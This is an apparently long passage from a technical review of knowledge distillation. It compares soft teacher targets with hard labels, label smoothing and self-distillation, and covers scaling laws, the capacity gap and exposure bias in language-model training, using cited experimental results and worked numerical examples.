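Convexity matters because it guarantees a single best solution. A deep network has many, and the path of training determines which one it finds, so a change that improves the gradients can also change which solution the student reaches. In Allen-Zhu and Li's theory, for example, a network trained on hard labels stops learning after it finds one view of each class, and training longer would not help it find the other. Soft targets keep the network's gradients from vanishing, which helps optimization and also leads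 to fewer errors on new images.

There must also be more examples than the teacher has weights. A teacher whose curve can pass through all three points outputs 0, 3 and 3, so its student is training on the labels. Xie and colleagues cite work by Ildiz and others, who found a similar divide in linear regression. No teacher can improve on the labels when there are more examples than features, but a well-chosen one can reduce the student's error on new data when there are fewer.

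These assumptions fit a small convex model with plenty of data much better than they fit the networks in most distillation experiments. Language models may be an intermediate case. They are far from convex, but they are often trained on each piece of text only once, so they have little chance to overfit. Scaling experiments also suggest that distillation's advantage fades when data are plentiful.

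Even when soft targets only speed up learning, they can appear to improve generalization, because most experiments compare the two students after the same number of epochs. If neither has finished learning, the faster one will be more accurate. In the radiologist example, stopping both students after the same number of steps leaves the label-trained one with 2.3 times the error variance, although both were converging to the same solution. For training runs that cost millions of dollars, this difference matters as much as any other gain in accuracy. Finding out whether the difference is permanent requires training the label-trained student for longer to see whether it catches up.

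Ba and Caruana's learning curves allow a rough version of this test. They follow shallow networks with 8,000 hidden units on TIMIT for about 14 epochs. The student did not overfit. Even with dropout, the networks trained on the original labels began to overfit before they became as accurate as the student, so more steps would not have helped them catch up.

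## Would any softened label or other regularization do as well?

Shallow networks trained on labels overfitted on TIMIT while the student did not, so Ba and Caruana remarked that more effective regularization might close some of the accuracy gap. Their CIFAR-10 experiment suggests the same. The network trained on labels used dropout, while students of the same design used no regularization, though their million extra images would also have kept them from overfitting.

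If soft targets help only by preventing overfitting, their content doesn't matter. A bad teacher should then help about as much as a good one, and so should labels softened by a formula.

### Softening labels without a teacher

Label smoothing is the simplest such formula. It moves a small share ε of the probability from the labeled class to a uniform distribution over all K classes:

$$\tilde y_k=(1-\varepsilon)\,y_k+\frac{\varepsilon}{K}$$

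With three classes and ε = 0.1, the target for the cat photograph is 0.933 for cat and 0.033 each for dog and truck. With a hard label, the loss keeps falling as the cat logit grows relative to the other two. With the smoothed label, the loss is lowest when the cat logit exceeds each of the others by ln(0.933/0.033), or about 3.3, and a larger gap raises it. Every cat photograph gets the same target, whether or not the cat looks like a dog.

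*Revisiting Knowledge Distillation via Label Smoothing Regularization* (Yuan, Tay and colleagues, 2019) describes distillation as label smoothing with a learned distribution. This is because, at a temperature of 1, distillation trains the student on the mixed target (1 − λ)y + λp, where y is the hard label and p is the teacher's distribution, and replacing p with the uniform distribution gives label smoothing. Tang and colleagues similarly call distillation an adaptive version of label smoothing.

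The algebra is correct, but it would hold for any distribution in place of p, even a badly wrong one, so it can't show whether the choice of distribution matters.

### Bad teachers and an invented one

To find out, Yuan and colleagues used teachers that were less accurate than their students. They trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR-100 for a single epoch, which left it with 15.48% accuracy, and distilled it into MobileNetV2, a compact image network. The student's accuracy rose from 68.38% with labels alone to 70.65%. A fully trained ResNet18 raised it to 71.05%, so the poorly trained teacher produced 85% of the gain that the fully trained one did. They also reversed the usual roles by using MobileNetV2 to teach the more accurate ResNet18, which improved from 75.87% to 77.28%.

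These students also trained on the original labels, which limits the harm a bad teacher can do. This teacher had also learned something, since 15% accuracy is fifteen times what guessing would give on 100 classes. In Qin and colleagues' experiments, the low-ranked probabilities of an even less accurate teacher were useful. On TinyImageNet, the one-epoch teacher reached only 9.41% accuracy but raised the accuracy of ShuffleNetV2, another compact network, by 0.15 points, compared with 0.68 for a fully trained teacher.

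A ResNet50 teacher stopped after 50 of its 200 epochs, at 45.82% accuracy, improved MobileNetV2 by 3.09 points, while the fully trained ResNet50 improved it by 2.66. The partly trained teacher might have helped more because its targets were softer, or because its predictions were closer to the true class probabilities, which Ren and colleagues found can happen partway through training. This result therefore fits the rival view no better than it fits the alternatives.

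Yuan and colleagues' "virtual" teacher is a stronger test because it contains no knowledge beyond the label. It gives the correct class a probability of 0.99, divides the rest evenly among the other classes, and then flattens the result with a temperature of at least 20. With 100 classes and a temperature of 20, the target probability is about 0.016 for the correct class and 0.010 for each of the others. Training applies the same temperature to the student's outputs, so a student that matches this target gives the correct class a probability of 0.99 at a temperature of 1.

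The table gives the gain over training on the original labels, in percentage points.

| Student and dataset | Label smoothing | Virtual teacher | Real teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-100 | 0.94 | 2.50 | 2.67 |
| ShuffleNetV2, CIFAR-100 | 0.49 | 1.75 | 1.71 |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-100 | 1.39 | 1.49 | 1.32 |
| MobileNetV2, TinyImageNet | 1.18 | 1.41 | 1.47 |
| ResNet50, TinyImageNet | 0.16 | 0.45 | 0.68 |
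| ResNet18, ImageNet | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.56 |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that regularization matters at least as much as information about similar classes. Their CIFAR-100 comparison supports this but leaves out the best real teachers. A ResNeXt29, the most accurate of their CIFAR-100 teachers, raised MobileNetV2's accuracy by 3.27 points and ResNet18's by 1.97, more than the virtual teacher did. The real teacher also did better than the virtual one on ImageNet. The effect also depends on how the labels are softened. Neither label smoothing nor the virtual teacher uses the image to set its targets, yet their gains on the two compact CIFAR-100 networks differ by a factor of about three.

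Lanzillotta and colleagues repeated the comparison with label smoothing on datasets of different sizes. A method that works by preventing overfitting should help most when examples are scarce. On CIFAR-100, distillation gained far more on small datasets than on the full one, but label smoothing's gain stayed between 0.4 and 0.6 points at every size. On CIFAR-10, label smoothing slightly lowered accuracy at every size except the full one.

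They reject the label-smoothing hypothesis on these grounds. Their conclusion seems safe for small datasets, but the teachers in those experiments had also learned from images the students never saw, and no regularizer could make up for that. The results with the full dataset are the fair test. Label smoothing gained 0.47 points on CIFAR-100, compared with 2.12 for distillation, and 0.28 points on CIFAR-10, compared with 1.53, or about a fifth as much in both cases.

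### Equally soft but not equally useful

In *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, Müller, Kornblith and Hinton compared targets from different sources at the same softness. They distilled a ResNet-56 into AlexNet, an older and less accurate convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. They measured softness as the average probability the targets give to wrong classes, scaled so that it equals ε for label smoothing. They varied the teacher's softness by changing the temperature, and trained the students only on the teacher's outputs.

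Every student whose teacher was trained on hard labels was more accurate than the AlexNets trained with label smoothing. Label smoothing slightly lowered AlexNet's accuracy, so softening the labels did not by itself improve accuracy on this task.

They then used label smoothing to train the teacher. On MNIST, a teacher trained with dropout had an error rate of 0.67% and its student 0.74%. Replacing dropout with label smoothing lowered the teacher's error rate to 0.59% but raised the student's to 0.91%. The difference between the students is only 17 of the 10,000 test digits, but the CIFAR-10 results were similar. Label smoothing again made the teachers more accurate, but their students did no better than AlexNets trained directly with label smoothing, and sometimes did worse.

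Müller and colleagues attribute this to smoothing evening out each example's resemblance to other classes. To measure the lost information, they took 600 training images from two classes and estimated how much information the difference between the two logits carries about which image the network received. The estimate rose early in training and then fell. With label smoothing, it fell further and ended only slightly above log 2, the amount that remains when the output identifies only the class.

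Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation*, dispute the practical conclusion that teachers trained with label smoothing produce worse students. They report that students of smoothed teachers did as well as other students or better in image classification and translation. They agree that smoothing erases information about how much a particular poodle looks like a tench, a fish, but argue that this information isn't needed to tell the two apart. They argue that smoothing also moves toy poodles and miniature poodles further apart, which makes these similar classes easier to distinguish. In their experiments, the more accurate teacher produced the better student whether or not it had been trained with label smoothing. *Revisiting Label Smoothing and Knowledge Distillation Compatibility* (2022) presents the two conclusions as an unresolved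 contradiction.

Whichever side is right, softness alone makes for poor targets. In Müller and colleagues' experiments, soft targets were less useful when they had lost information about individual images. In Shen and colleagues' experiments, students' performance depended on their teacher's accuracy, which shouldn't matter if the content of the targets is irrelevant.

### Shrinkage without soft labels

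Distillation can regularize a student even when the targets are plain numbers, with no classes to spread probability over. Mobahi and colleagues showed this for regression that penalizes complicated functions. Their result is easiest to follow in ridge regression, which treats each independent direction of the data separately.

Let d be the variance of the inputs along one direction, ŵ the weight that would fit the targets best, and c the strength of the penalty. Ridge regression picks the w that minimizes d(w − ŵ)² + cw², which is

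$$w=\frac{d}{d+c}\,\hat w$$

A student trained on the teacher's predictions starts from w instead of ŵ and shrinks it by the same factor again. After t rounds, counting the teacher as the first, the weight is (d/(d + c))ᵗŵ. Weights along directions with a small d shrink much faster than those along directions with a large d.

Suppose c = 1 and the labels have two components. One is a real pattern of size 1, in a direction where d = 9, so each round multiplies it by 0.9. The other is noise of size 0.5, in a direction where d = 1, so each round halves it. The ideal prediction would have the pattern at its full size of 1 and no noise.

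| Model | Pattern | Noise | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels themselves | 1 | 0.5 | 0.250 |
| Teacher | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.073 |
| First student | 0.81 | 0.125 | 0.052 |
| Second student | 0.729 | 0.063 | 0.077 |
| Ninth student | 0.349 | 0.0005 | 0.424 |

The first student performs better than its teacher because it loses more noise than pattern. By the second student, little noise is left, and further rounds mostly remove the pattern. Distillation helps here only if the noise is in the weak directions. If the real pattern had been in the direction with d = 1, the student would have lost it first.

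A stronger penalty on the teacher can't fully replace the student in this example. The best single fit, with c at about 1.7, has an error of 0.060. However strong the penalty, a single fit can't shrink the noise more than nine times as much as the pattern, because the ratio of the two variances is nine. Repeated rounds have no such limit, and after four rounds the noise has shrunk more than ten times as much as the pattern.

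In Mobahi and colleagues' version, c changes from round to round because they fix the training error allowed in each fit. As the targets shrink, this allowance becomes larger relative to them, until the best function is zero everywhere. When they fitted 11 noisy points from a sine wave, self-distillation first improved the curve and then flattened it, and the solution collapsed after four fits.

They similarly found that the test accuracy of ResNets on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, averaged over ten chains of self-distillation, rose for some rounds and then fell. Accuracy on the original training labels declined, as one would expect from growing regularization. They also trained networks from scratch and stopped them at the training losses that the self-distilled networks had reached. The test accuracies differed, so self-distillation isn't equivalent to early stopping.

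This regularization depends on what the teacher learned, because the teacher's fit determines which components shrink. A uniform distribution has no such components. Mobahi and colleagues' result therefore supports Ba and Caruana's remark about overfitting, but not the claim that any soft label would do.

### Students that do not copy

If a student improves by shrinking its teacher's function, it can't be an exact copy of its teacher. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) measured how often students and teachers choose the same class. When they distilled a ResNet-20 into an identical network on CIFAR-100, the two agreed on only 77% of test images. When they distilled an ensemble of five ResNet-56 networks into one, agreement reached at most 86%, whichever image distortions they used. Students of a different teacher often agreed with the ensemble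 nearly as much, so part of this agreement arises because accurate networks give the same correct answers.

The identical student had enough capacity to match its teacher perfectly, since it could have had the same weights, but gradient descent didn't find them. Even on the training images, agreement was 79% after 300 epochs and 83% after 5,000. Stanton and colleagues then started students partway between random weights and the teacher's weights. A student that started 37.5% of the way to the teacher's weights reached nearly complete agreement, but one that started 25% of the way settled on a different and worse solution.

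Even when a student copies its teacher poorly, how much the content of the targets matters depends on the teacher. In self-distillation with a ResNet-56, adding artificial images to the training set raised the student's agreement with the teacher but lowered its accuracy. With an ensemble of three networks as the teacher, the same change raised agreement and slightly raised accuracy. Closer copying should usually help a student when the teacher is much stronger, but a student can't surpass a teacher of equal ability by copying it perfectly.

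Later evidence on agreement is mixed. Lanzillotta and colleagues found that across dataset sizes, students that agreed more with their teachers also gained more from distillation. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that distillation raised agreement in language models tested on mathematical and commonsense reasoning, but agreement had only a weak, statistically insignificant correlation with performance.

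Nagarajan, Menon and colleagues (2023), in *On student-teacher deviations in distillation*, compared the probabilities that the teacher and student gave to the teacher's top class on each example. The student was often even less confident than the teacher where the teacher had low confidence on image tasks, and often even more confident where the teacher was confident on most language tasks. They saw this exaggeration in more than 20 combinations of network and dataset, including self-distillation. General softening is a poor explanation for the language results, because label smoothing lowers confidence most where it is highest.

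Their explanation is a form of shrinkage that needs no penalty. In linear regression, gradient descent learns strong directions before weak ones. After training for a time t, it has covered a fraction 1 − e^(−λt) of the way along a direction of strength λ. For a student whose teacher stopped at time T, the fraction is

$$(1-e^{-\lambda t})(1-e^{-\lambda T})$$

Suppose one direction has a strength of 1, another has a strength of 0.1, and the teacher stops training at T = 3. At the point in training when each model has learned 90% of the strong direction, the teacher has learned 21% of the weak one and the student only 7%. This difference disappears if the teacher trains until it has learned both directions completely.

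Nagarajan and colleagues observed the same bias in a small fully connected network and a convolutional one. They argue that this bias causes both the exaggerated confidence and the higher accuracy, which would explain why students can benefit from failing to match their teachers. Other mismatches, such as random ones, would presumably make students worse.

### Adding softness to a language model's targets

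Distillation can improve a language model's pretraining even when the model reads each piece of text only once. In *Perturbing Inputs Improves Pretraining Distillation* (2026), Cai, Dong and colleagues trained a student with 135 million parameters on 4.2 billion tokens without repeating any. Distillation from a teacher with 1.7 billion parameters lowered the validation loss by 0.017 nats (the unit of cross-entropy with natural logarithms) compared with training on the actual next tokens. That gain can't come from preventing the student from memorizing repeated text, though it may come from the teacher's own pretraining.

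They then added noise to the input text for the first half of training, mixing each token with small random amounts of eight others. The student learned to match the teacher's predictions on this noisy text. The second half was ordinary distillation. Adding the noise lowered the loss by a further 0.019 nats in one run and by 0.015 on average over three.

Noise also made the teacher less certain, raising the entropy of its predictions from 1.97 to 2.46 nats. Cai and colleagues therefore checked whether softer targets alone were enough. They left the text clean and softened the teacher's predictions to the same entropy, once with a temperature of 1.15 and once by label smoothing. Neither method gained more than 0.003 nats, which is about the smallest difference their evaluation could detect.

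Other controls suggest that the gain comes mostly from the teacher's predictions on noisy text. The student kept about 90% of the gain when only the teacher received noisy inputs, and about a third when only the student did. Training on noisy inputs without a teacher gained 0.003 nats, and using a less accurate teacher on clean text for the first half of training gained no more than that.

The control adds softness to targets that were already soft, so it doesn't measure what a student gains when soft targets replace hard ones. It also doesn't rule out every kind of regularization. Averaging the teacher's predictions over four random draws of noise leaves the expected target unchanged, but it reduced the gain from noise from 0.012 to 0.008 nats. Randomness in the targets may therefore help by discouraging the student from fitting every detail. But that difference is small, and the gain from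 noise varied by up to 0.008 nats between random seeds.

Cai and colleagues' runs with repeated text nearly test Ba and Caruana's remark directly. The student was trained on the same 262 million tokens 16 times, so it could overfit. The table gives its validation loss at two strengths of weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

| Training target | Weight decay 0.1 | Weight decay 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
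| Actual next tokens | 3.337 | 3.230 |
| Teacher's predictions | 3.202 | 3.169 |
| Difference | 0.135 | 0.061 |

Stronger weight decay closed more than half of the gap, and a value chosen for training on the actual tokens might have closed more. So with repeated data, much of the teacher's benefit was regularization that a simpler method could also provide. The remaining gap was still more than three times the gap with fresh text. Some of it may come from what the teacher had learned elsewhere, since 262 million tokens is very little text for a language model.

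In image classification with the full dataset, softness alone usually accounts for between a fifth and two fifths of distillation's gain. The lower figure comes from Lanzillotta and colleagues. Label smoothing gave about 40% of the gain in Tang and colleagues' experiments on both CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and Furlanello and colleagues' shuffled targets gave 38%. Exceptions include Müller and colleagues' AlexNet, which gained nothing from softness, and Yuan and colleagues' virtual teacher, which matched some real teachers. The virtual teacher is the best evidence that other regularization can do as well as distillation, but it did worst against the most accurate teachers and on the largest dataset.

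## When do hard labels match or beat soft targets in language models?

A language model's original label is the token that came next in the training text. After "she poured the milk into the", a writer might continue with "glass", "bowl" or "pan", so the label is partly a matter of chance even when the text has no mistakes. By the variance argument, soft targets should therefore help a lot. Xie and colleagues' GPT-2 experiment fits that prediction, since distillation saved the most steps on the least predictable text. But pretraining, the first stage of a language model's training, uses so much text that the model reads most of it only once, which leaves little overfitting for a teacher to prevent.

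The abundance of text also favors the original labels, which should beat soft targets when there is enough of it. Training on more text averages out the noise in the labels but not a teacher's consistent errors, as the example of the teacher that always outputs 0.65 showed.

### Original text catches up

To find out how much text that takes, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues trained language models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of C4 web text (*Distillation Scaling Laws*, 2025). The students learned only from the teacher's probabilities, at a temperature of 1, which worked better than higher or lower temperatures.

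They summarized the results with scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to many training runs. For a model with N parameters trained on D tokens of original text, the validation loss in nats is about

$$L(N,D)=1.220+\left(\frac{3355}{N^{0.408}}+\frac{18186}{D^{0.431}}\right)^{0.452}$$

For a model with a billion parameters, this formula gives a loss of 2.37 after 20 billion tokens and 2.16 after 500 billion. More training text can't bring the loss below 2.08, because a model of that size can't represent a better solution. Another formula, fitted to 697 distillation runs, predicts a student's loss from its size, the number of tokens it is trained on and its teacher's loss.

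With a modest amount of text, students learned more from a good teacher than from the original tokens. With enough text or compute, they learned as much or more from the original tokens, though larger students took longer to reach that point. Busbridge and colleagues explain that a teacher changes how a student learns but not which functions it can represent, so the student's lowest possible loss stays the same. According to their formulas, a distilled student approaches that loss only with the best possible teacher for it.

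This is close to Xie and colleagues' claim that distillation leads to the same solution sooner. But Busbridge and colleagues trained each teacher on a different part of C4 from its student, so part of the early advantage comes from extra data, as in Lanzillotta and colleagues' experiments. The exact crossover is also uncertain because the formulas have errors of up to about 1%, or 0.02 nats, which is slightly more than the whole gain from ordinary distillation in Cai and colleagues' experiment with perturbed inputs.

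By contrast, Busbridge and colleagues cite a 2022 image study in which Beyer and others found that distillation works best when training continues for a very large number of epochs. Busbridge and colleagues aren't sure why the results differ, but one difference is that Beyer's student models saw the same images many times. The original labels therefore added nothing new after the first epoch, whereas a language model gets new labels with every passage.

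### What the teacher costs

The comparison so far leaves out the teacher's compute. Running a model on a token takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter, and training on that token takes about three times as many. Suppose a student with a billion parameters learns from 100 billion tokens, and its teacher has 7 billion parameters and trained on 140 billion tokens. The table shows how much original text the student could have trained on with the same compute, and the loss predicted by the formula for original text.

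| Costs included | Operations | Equivalent original text | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the student | 6 × 10²⁰ | 100 billion tokens | 2.24 |
| Also running the teacher | 2 × 10²¹ | 333 billion tokens | 2.18 |
| Also training the teacher | 7.9 × 10²¹ | 1.3 trillion tokens | 2.14 |

If the teacher hasn't been trained yet, training the student accounts for only 8% of the total compute, and the distilled student has to get below 2.14 to justify that total. Busbridge and colleagues looked for the best split of a compute budget between teacher and student. When the budget had to cover the teacher's training, the best distilled student was worse than a model trained on original text at all but very large budgets, where the two were about equal. Distillation can still be worthwhile if the teacher already exists, teaches many students or has another use.

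Large developers often have such a teacher. Busbridge and colleagues report that distillation in pretraining produced more capable models than training on the original text did in Google's Gemma and Gemini families, Nvidia's Minitron and Apple's AFM. They also cite a 2024 paper by Liu and others that found the opposite. Busbridge and colleagues found no account of how developers had chosen the teacher's size with total compute in mind. Without that, the successful results show that distillation can improve a model, but not that it was the best use of the compute.

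### A better teacher can produce a worse student

As Busbridge and colleagues improved the teacher, the student's loss first fell and then, in some cases, rose again. Researchers call this the capacity gap. The teacher's size alone doesn't cause it, because the student's loss in these experiments depended on the teacher's loss, whether the teacher reached that loss through more parameters or more training text. The KL divergence between teacher and student kept growing as the teachers improved, so better teachers were harder to copy.

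Busbridge and colleagues proved that a capacity gap can occur in a simple kind of regression. For example, suppose the correct function has four independent parts, each of size 1, and the student can learn only two of them. Suppose also that the squared sizes of the parts in each model, teacher or student, can add up to at most 1.

| | Teacher that can learn two parts | Teacher that can learn all four |
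|---|---|---|
| Size of each learned part | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Teacher's squared error | 2.17 | 1.00 |
| Student's squared error | 2.17 | 2.50 |

The better teacher divides its limited total among four parts, so it learns the student's two parts less fully. The student copies those weaker versions and can't use the teacher's other two parts. A student that learned directly from the correct function would give each of its two parts a size of 0.71, so the original labels match the worse teacher and beat the better one.

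The effect depends entirely on the limit on the teacher. Without it, the better teacher would learn every part at full size, and the student would do as well as its own limit allowed. Real networks have no such fixed total, so the proof shows one way a capacity gap can arise but doesn't explain why one arises in language models. Busbridge and colleagues found the same pattern in small networks without this explicit limit. On an artificial task that mixed easy and hard cases, a student improved and then got worse as its teacher grew wider, or as a teacher of fixed width trained on more data.

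Larger students also need better teachers. When trained on 20 tokens per parameter, students with 198 million parameters did better with every teacher tested than they would have with the original text, but students with 1.82 billion did better only with teachers trained with the largest compute budget.

### Twenty-four teachers for one student

In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, Lu and Liu (2026) trained 24 teachers, one for each combination of four model sizes (0.7 to 8 billion parameters) and six amounts of training text (10 to 300 billion tokens). They used each teacher to train a student with 1.7 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens of educational web text. The student's loss combined the teacher's probabilities with the original tokens, and they tried six weights for the teacher's part, from 0.2 to 1. The baseline was a student trained without a teacher on the same text in the same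 order.

Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so a 1% reduction in perplexity lowers the loss by about 0.01 nats. In-domain perplexity is measured on unseen text of the same kind as the training text. Out-of-domain perplexity is an average over 11 other collections, including code, legal cases and news, and downstream accuracy is an average over 15 multiple-choice benchmarks. The table gives the percentage improvement over the baseline at the best weight for each measure.

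| Teacher's parameters and training text | In-domain | Out-of-domain | Downstream |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 billion, 10 billion tokens | −2.9 | −3.2 | −0.5 |
| 0.7 billion, 50 billion tokens | −0.3 | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| 1.7 billion, 50 billion tokens | 1.0 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| 1.7 billion, 300 billion tokens | 3.3 | 7.6 | 4.3 |
| 3.8 billion, 300 billion tokens | 4.3 | 7.4 | 3.5 |
| 8.0 billion, 30 billion tokens | 3.2 | 5.4 | 4.3 |
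| 8.0 billion, 300 billion tokens | 4.0 | 7.2 | 2.8 |

The weakest teachers made the student worse on all three measures, but a teacher of the same size as the student, trained on the same amount of text, improved them all. This resembles Furlanello and colleagues' self-distillation results on images, but without the repeated data. Lu and Liu drew both models' text at random from one pool, so the two training sets were not identical, and the teacher could pass on something from passages the student wasn't trained on.

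Training longer on the original text is also a better use of compute than distilling from the equal teacher. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens of original text had an in-domain perplexity of 11.2, 8% lower than the 50-billion-token baseline's 12.2. Its average out-of-domain perplexity was about 11% lower. The longer run takes less compute than training a teacher on 50 billion tokens, running it and training a student, so Lu and Liu's figures support Busbridge and colleagues' conclusion about compute.

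Among teachers trained on 300 billion tokens, the downstream gain fell from 4.3% to 2.8% as the teacher grew from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. These percentages are relative to a baseline accuracy of about 40%, so the fall is only about 0.6 percentage points of accuracy. It is smaller still, from 3.2% to 2.8%, when a single weight is used for all three measures. Training the 8-billion-parameter teacher on 300 billion tokens instead of 30 billion lowered its student's downstream gain from 4.3% to 2.8%, whichever way the weight was chosen. In-domain perplexity barely shows a capacity gap, with gains of 4.3% from the 3.8-billion-parameter teacher and 4.0% from the largest.

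Lu and Liu also varied the student's size, giving both models 50 billion tokens each time. With equal teachers, the out-of-domain gain rose from 0.5% for students with 0.7 billion parameters to 7.1% for those with 8 billion, as Busbridge and colleagues' crossover would suggest. Fifty billion tokens is about 70 per parameter for the smallest student and only 6 for the largest, so the largest was much further from having learned all it could from original text. The in-domain gains don't show this pattern clearly. They were 0.1% for the smallest student, 0.8% for the largest and slightly higher for the two in between.

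### Should the original tokens stay in the loss?

When Lu and Liu trained the student only on the equal teacher's probabilities, without the original tokens as targets, in-domain perplexity was 5.9% worse than the baseline instead of 1.0% better. Out-of-domain perplexity was 5.6% worse and downstream accuracy was 0.9% worse. They conclude that tuning the mixture of original tokens and teacher probabilities is worthwhile with most teachers.

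Busbridge and colleagues recommend using the teacher's probabilities alone. In their tests, the student's loss hardly varied when the teacher's weight was above 0.5, and lower weights were better only with particularly weak teachers. *ALRA* (2026) describes a schedule by Peng and others that comes close to this recommendation. It raises the teacher's weight over the first 10% of training, holds it at its maximum for 89%, and lowers it in the last 1%.

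The two papers largely agree about strong teachers. With Lu and Liu's largest and longest-trained teacher, removing the original tokens reduced the in-domain gain only from 4.0% to 3.9%. The papers seem to disagree about equal teachers, where the difference of 6.9 percentage points is about 0.07 nats. A difference that large hardly fits a flat curve, unless an equal teacher counts as particularly weak.

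In Safaryan and colleagues' analysis, the original tokens correct a teacher's bias but add some noise, so a student should need them more when its teacher is weaker. Busbridge and colleagues trained large students on smaller, weaker teachers without this correction. With a moderate amount of text, the students had a lower loss than their teachers. With more text, their loss rose again toward the teachers' because they were also learning to copy the teachers' mistakes.

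The original tokens can also make up for missing parts of a soft target. A full distribution over a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens takes 129 kilobytes per token of text, so engineers who store a teacher's outputs may keep only the highest probabilities. In Busbridge and colleagues' experiments, keeping the top 128 raised the student's loss by 0.11 nats. Adding the original tokens with a weight of 0.3 brought the loss within 0.01 nats of the loss with full distributions. The stored targets give zero probability to every token outside the top 128, but some of those tokens occur in the text, and the original labels restore them to the training targets.

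Keeping only the teacher's top token is worse still. Such hard pseudo-labels sometimes did nearly as well as soft targets in image classification, where an image usually has one correct class, but a sentence can have many correct continuations. If a teacher gives "glass" a probability of 0.5, "bowl" 0.3 and "pan" 0.2, a student that learns only from the top token will learn to predict "glass" every time. Busbridge and colleagues found that such students were overconfident, and that training them on more text made this worse. Students trained on the full distribution were well calibrated, and more text improved their calibration.

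### Larger gains outside the training domain

Lu and Liu's students usually improved more on unfamiliar kinds of text than on the kind they were trained on. This pattern helps test whether soft targets only speed up learning. If they do, a distilled student should resemble one trained on more original text. The rows for more text come from the average perplexities of Lu and Liu's 1.7-billion-parameter models, and all figures are percentage improvements over the baseline.

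| Change from the baseline | In-domain | Out-of-domain | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion tokens instead of 50 billion | 8.2 | 11.5 | 1.4 |
| 300 billion tokens instead of 50 billion | 16.4 | 18.5 | 1.1 |
| Equal teacher | 1.0 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 1.7 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens | 3.3 | 7.6 | 2.3 |
| 8.0 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens | 4.0 | 7.2 | 1.8 |

Training on more text also helped more out-of-domain than in-domain, but the difference was smaller than with distillation. A student that gained 3.3% in-domain from extra text would probably gain 4% or 5% out-of-domain, whereas the student of the 1.7-billion-parameter teacher gained 7.6%. The 0.7-billion-parameter teacher trained on 50 billion tokens made its student slightly worse in-domain but better out-of-domain, which extra text never did.

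This counts against a strict version of the speed-only account, in which the student follows the same path faster. It doesn't contradict Xie and colleagues' theorems, which cover much simpler models. The comparison is rough because Lu and Liu averaged the percentage gains over the 11 collections, while the rows for more text compare average perplexities, so a few hard collections can affect the two calculations differently. Choosing the best weight separately for each measure also makes the distilled students look slightly better. With one weight for all measures, the out-of-domain gain from the equal teacher is 3.0%.

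The results also do not show that the advantage lasts. The student trained on 100 billion tokens of original text had a larger out-of-domain gain than any distilled student, the best of which gained 8.9%. Soft targets may push a student toward a solution that transfers better, but training on more text improved out-of-domain performance more.

### Exact tokens and flexible tokens

Perplexity measures how well a student predicts text it didn't generate. When a language model answers a question, it has to continue from its own earlier tokens, including any mistakes. Exposure bias is the extra error that results from training a model on text from other sources and then having it continue its own.

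Even rare mistakes matter in a long answer. If 100 tokens in an answer have to be exactly right, and the student gets each one wrong 1% of the time, it will get all of them right 37% of the time. Reducing the error rate to 0.5% raises this to 61%.

In *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation*, Wang, Lv Kacuila and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in fine-tuning, the shorter training that follows pretraining. The teacher answered a set of prompts, about 66,000 of them for general reasoning, and the students learned from those answers. The soft target was the teacher's full distribution for the next token, and the hard label was the token the teacher had sampled from that distribution. Because both targets came from the teacher, the experiment doesn't show whether original, human-written text is better or worse than soft targets.

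The table gives average accuracy in percent on four reasoning benchmarks for two pairs of models.

| Student's training | Qwen2.5, 7 to 3 billion parameters | Llama, 8 to 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 44.39 | 14.40 |
| Sampled tokens only | 52.45 | 16.42 |
| Soft targets only | 51.87 | 23.25 |
| Fixed mixture | 53.56 | 24.23 |
| Best adaptive mixture | 55.16 | 26.27 |

Neither soft targets nor hard labels alone did better both times, but mixtures of the two did better than either. The variance argument doesn't predict this, because adding sampled tokens should only add noise without changing the average target.

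On text written by the teacher, students trained on the mixture matched the teacher's probabilities less closely than students trained on soft targets alone. Wang and colleagues split a student's error on its own text into its error on the teacher's text and its exposure bias. They measured both and found that the mixture reduced exposure bias by more than it increased the error on the teacher's text.

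They explain this by dividing the steps of an answer into bridges, where the next token must be exact, and gardens, where it can vary. For example, changing a plus sign to a minus sign can ruin a calculation, while replacing "excellent" with "great" does little harm. They define a step as a bridge if forcing a particular token there and letting the teacher write the rest would greatly increase the student's later errors in matching the teacher.

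Soft targets work well in gardens, where several next tokens are reasonable, because the student learns all of those choices from them. In bridges, where a wrong token would ruin the answer, soft targets can leave some probability on wrong tokens. A student that trains on sampled tokens sees a limited number of answers, usually twice each, and becomes more confident in those particular tokens. Wang and colleagues confirmed that its predictions had lower entropy. This confidence helps in bridges, where the teacher nearly always samples the right token, but reduces variety in gardens.

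Several experiments support this explanation. A Qwen2.5 student averaged 53.8% with an adaptive method that gave sampled tokens more weight where the teacher was confident. Reversing the rule lowered the average to 51.8%, slightly below soft targets alone. Wang and colleagues also built artificial languages in which they could calculate the effect of every possible wrong token. Training on sampled tokens worked better in bridges and training on soft targets worked better in gardens, while the mixture had the lowest exposure bias overall. In the artificial programming language, though, the method was designed to use hard labels at the risky steps, so that test was partly set up to succeed.

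On-policy distillation addresses exposure bias more directly by training the student on its own answers. The student writes an answer, and the teacher provides a soft target for each token. If sampled tokens help by reducing exposure bias, they should help less in on-policy training. For the Llama student, the best adaptive mixture added 3.0 points to ordinary soft-target training but only 0.4 points to on-policy training. For a Qwen2.5 coding model, the gain fell similarly, from 1.9 points to 0.3.

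On-policy training is slow because the student has to write the answers one token at a time. In Wang and colleagues' setup, each training step took 148 seconds, compared with 15 for the mixture. *PA1-OPD* (2026) describes a lighter version for pretraining, in which the student samples only one token after a passage of original text and the teacher supplies a soft target for what should come next.

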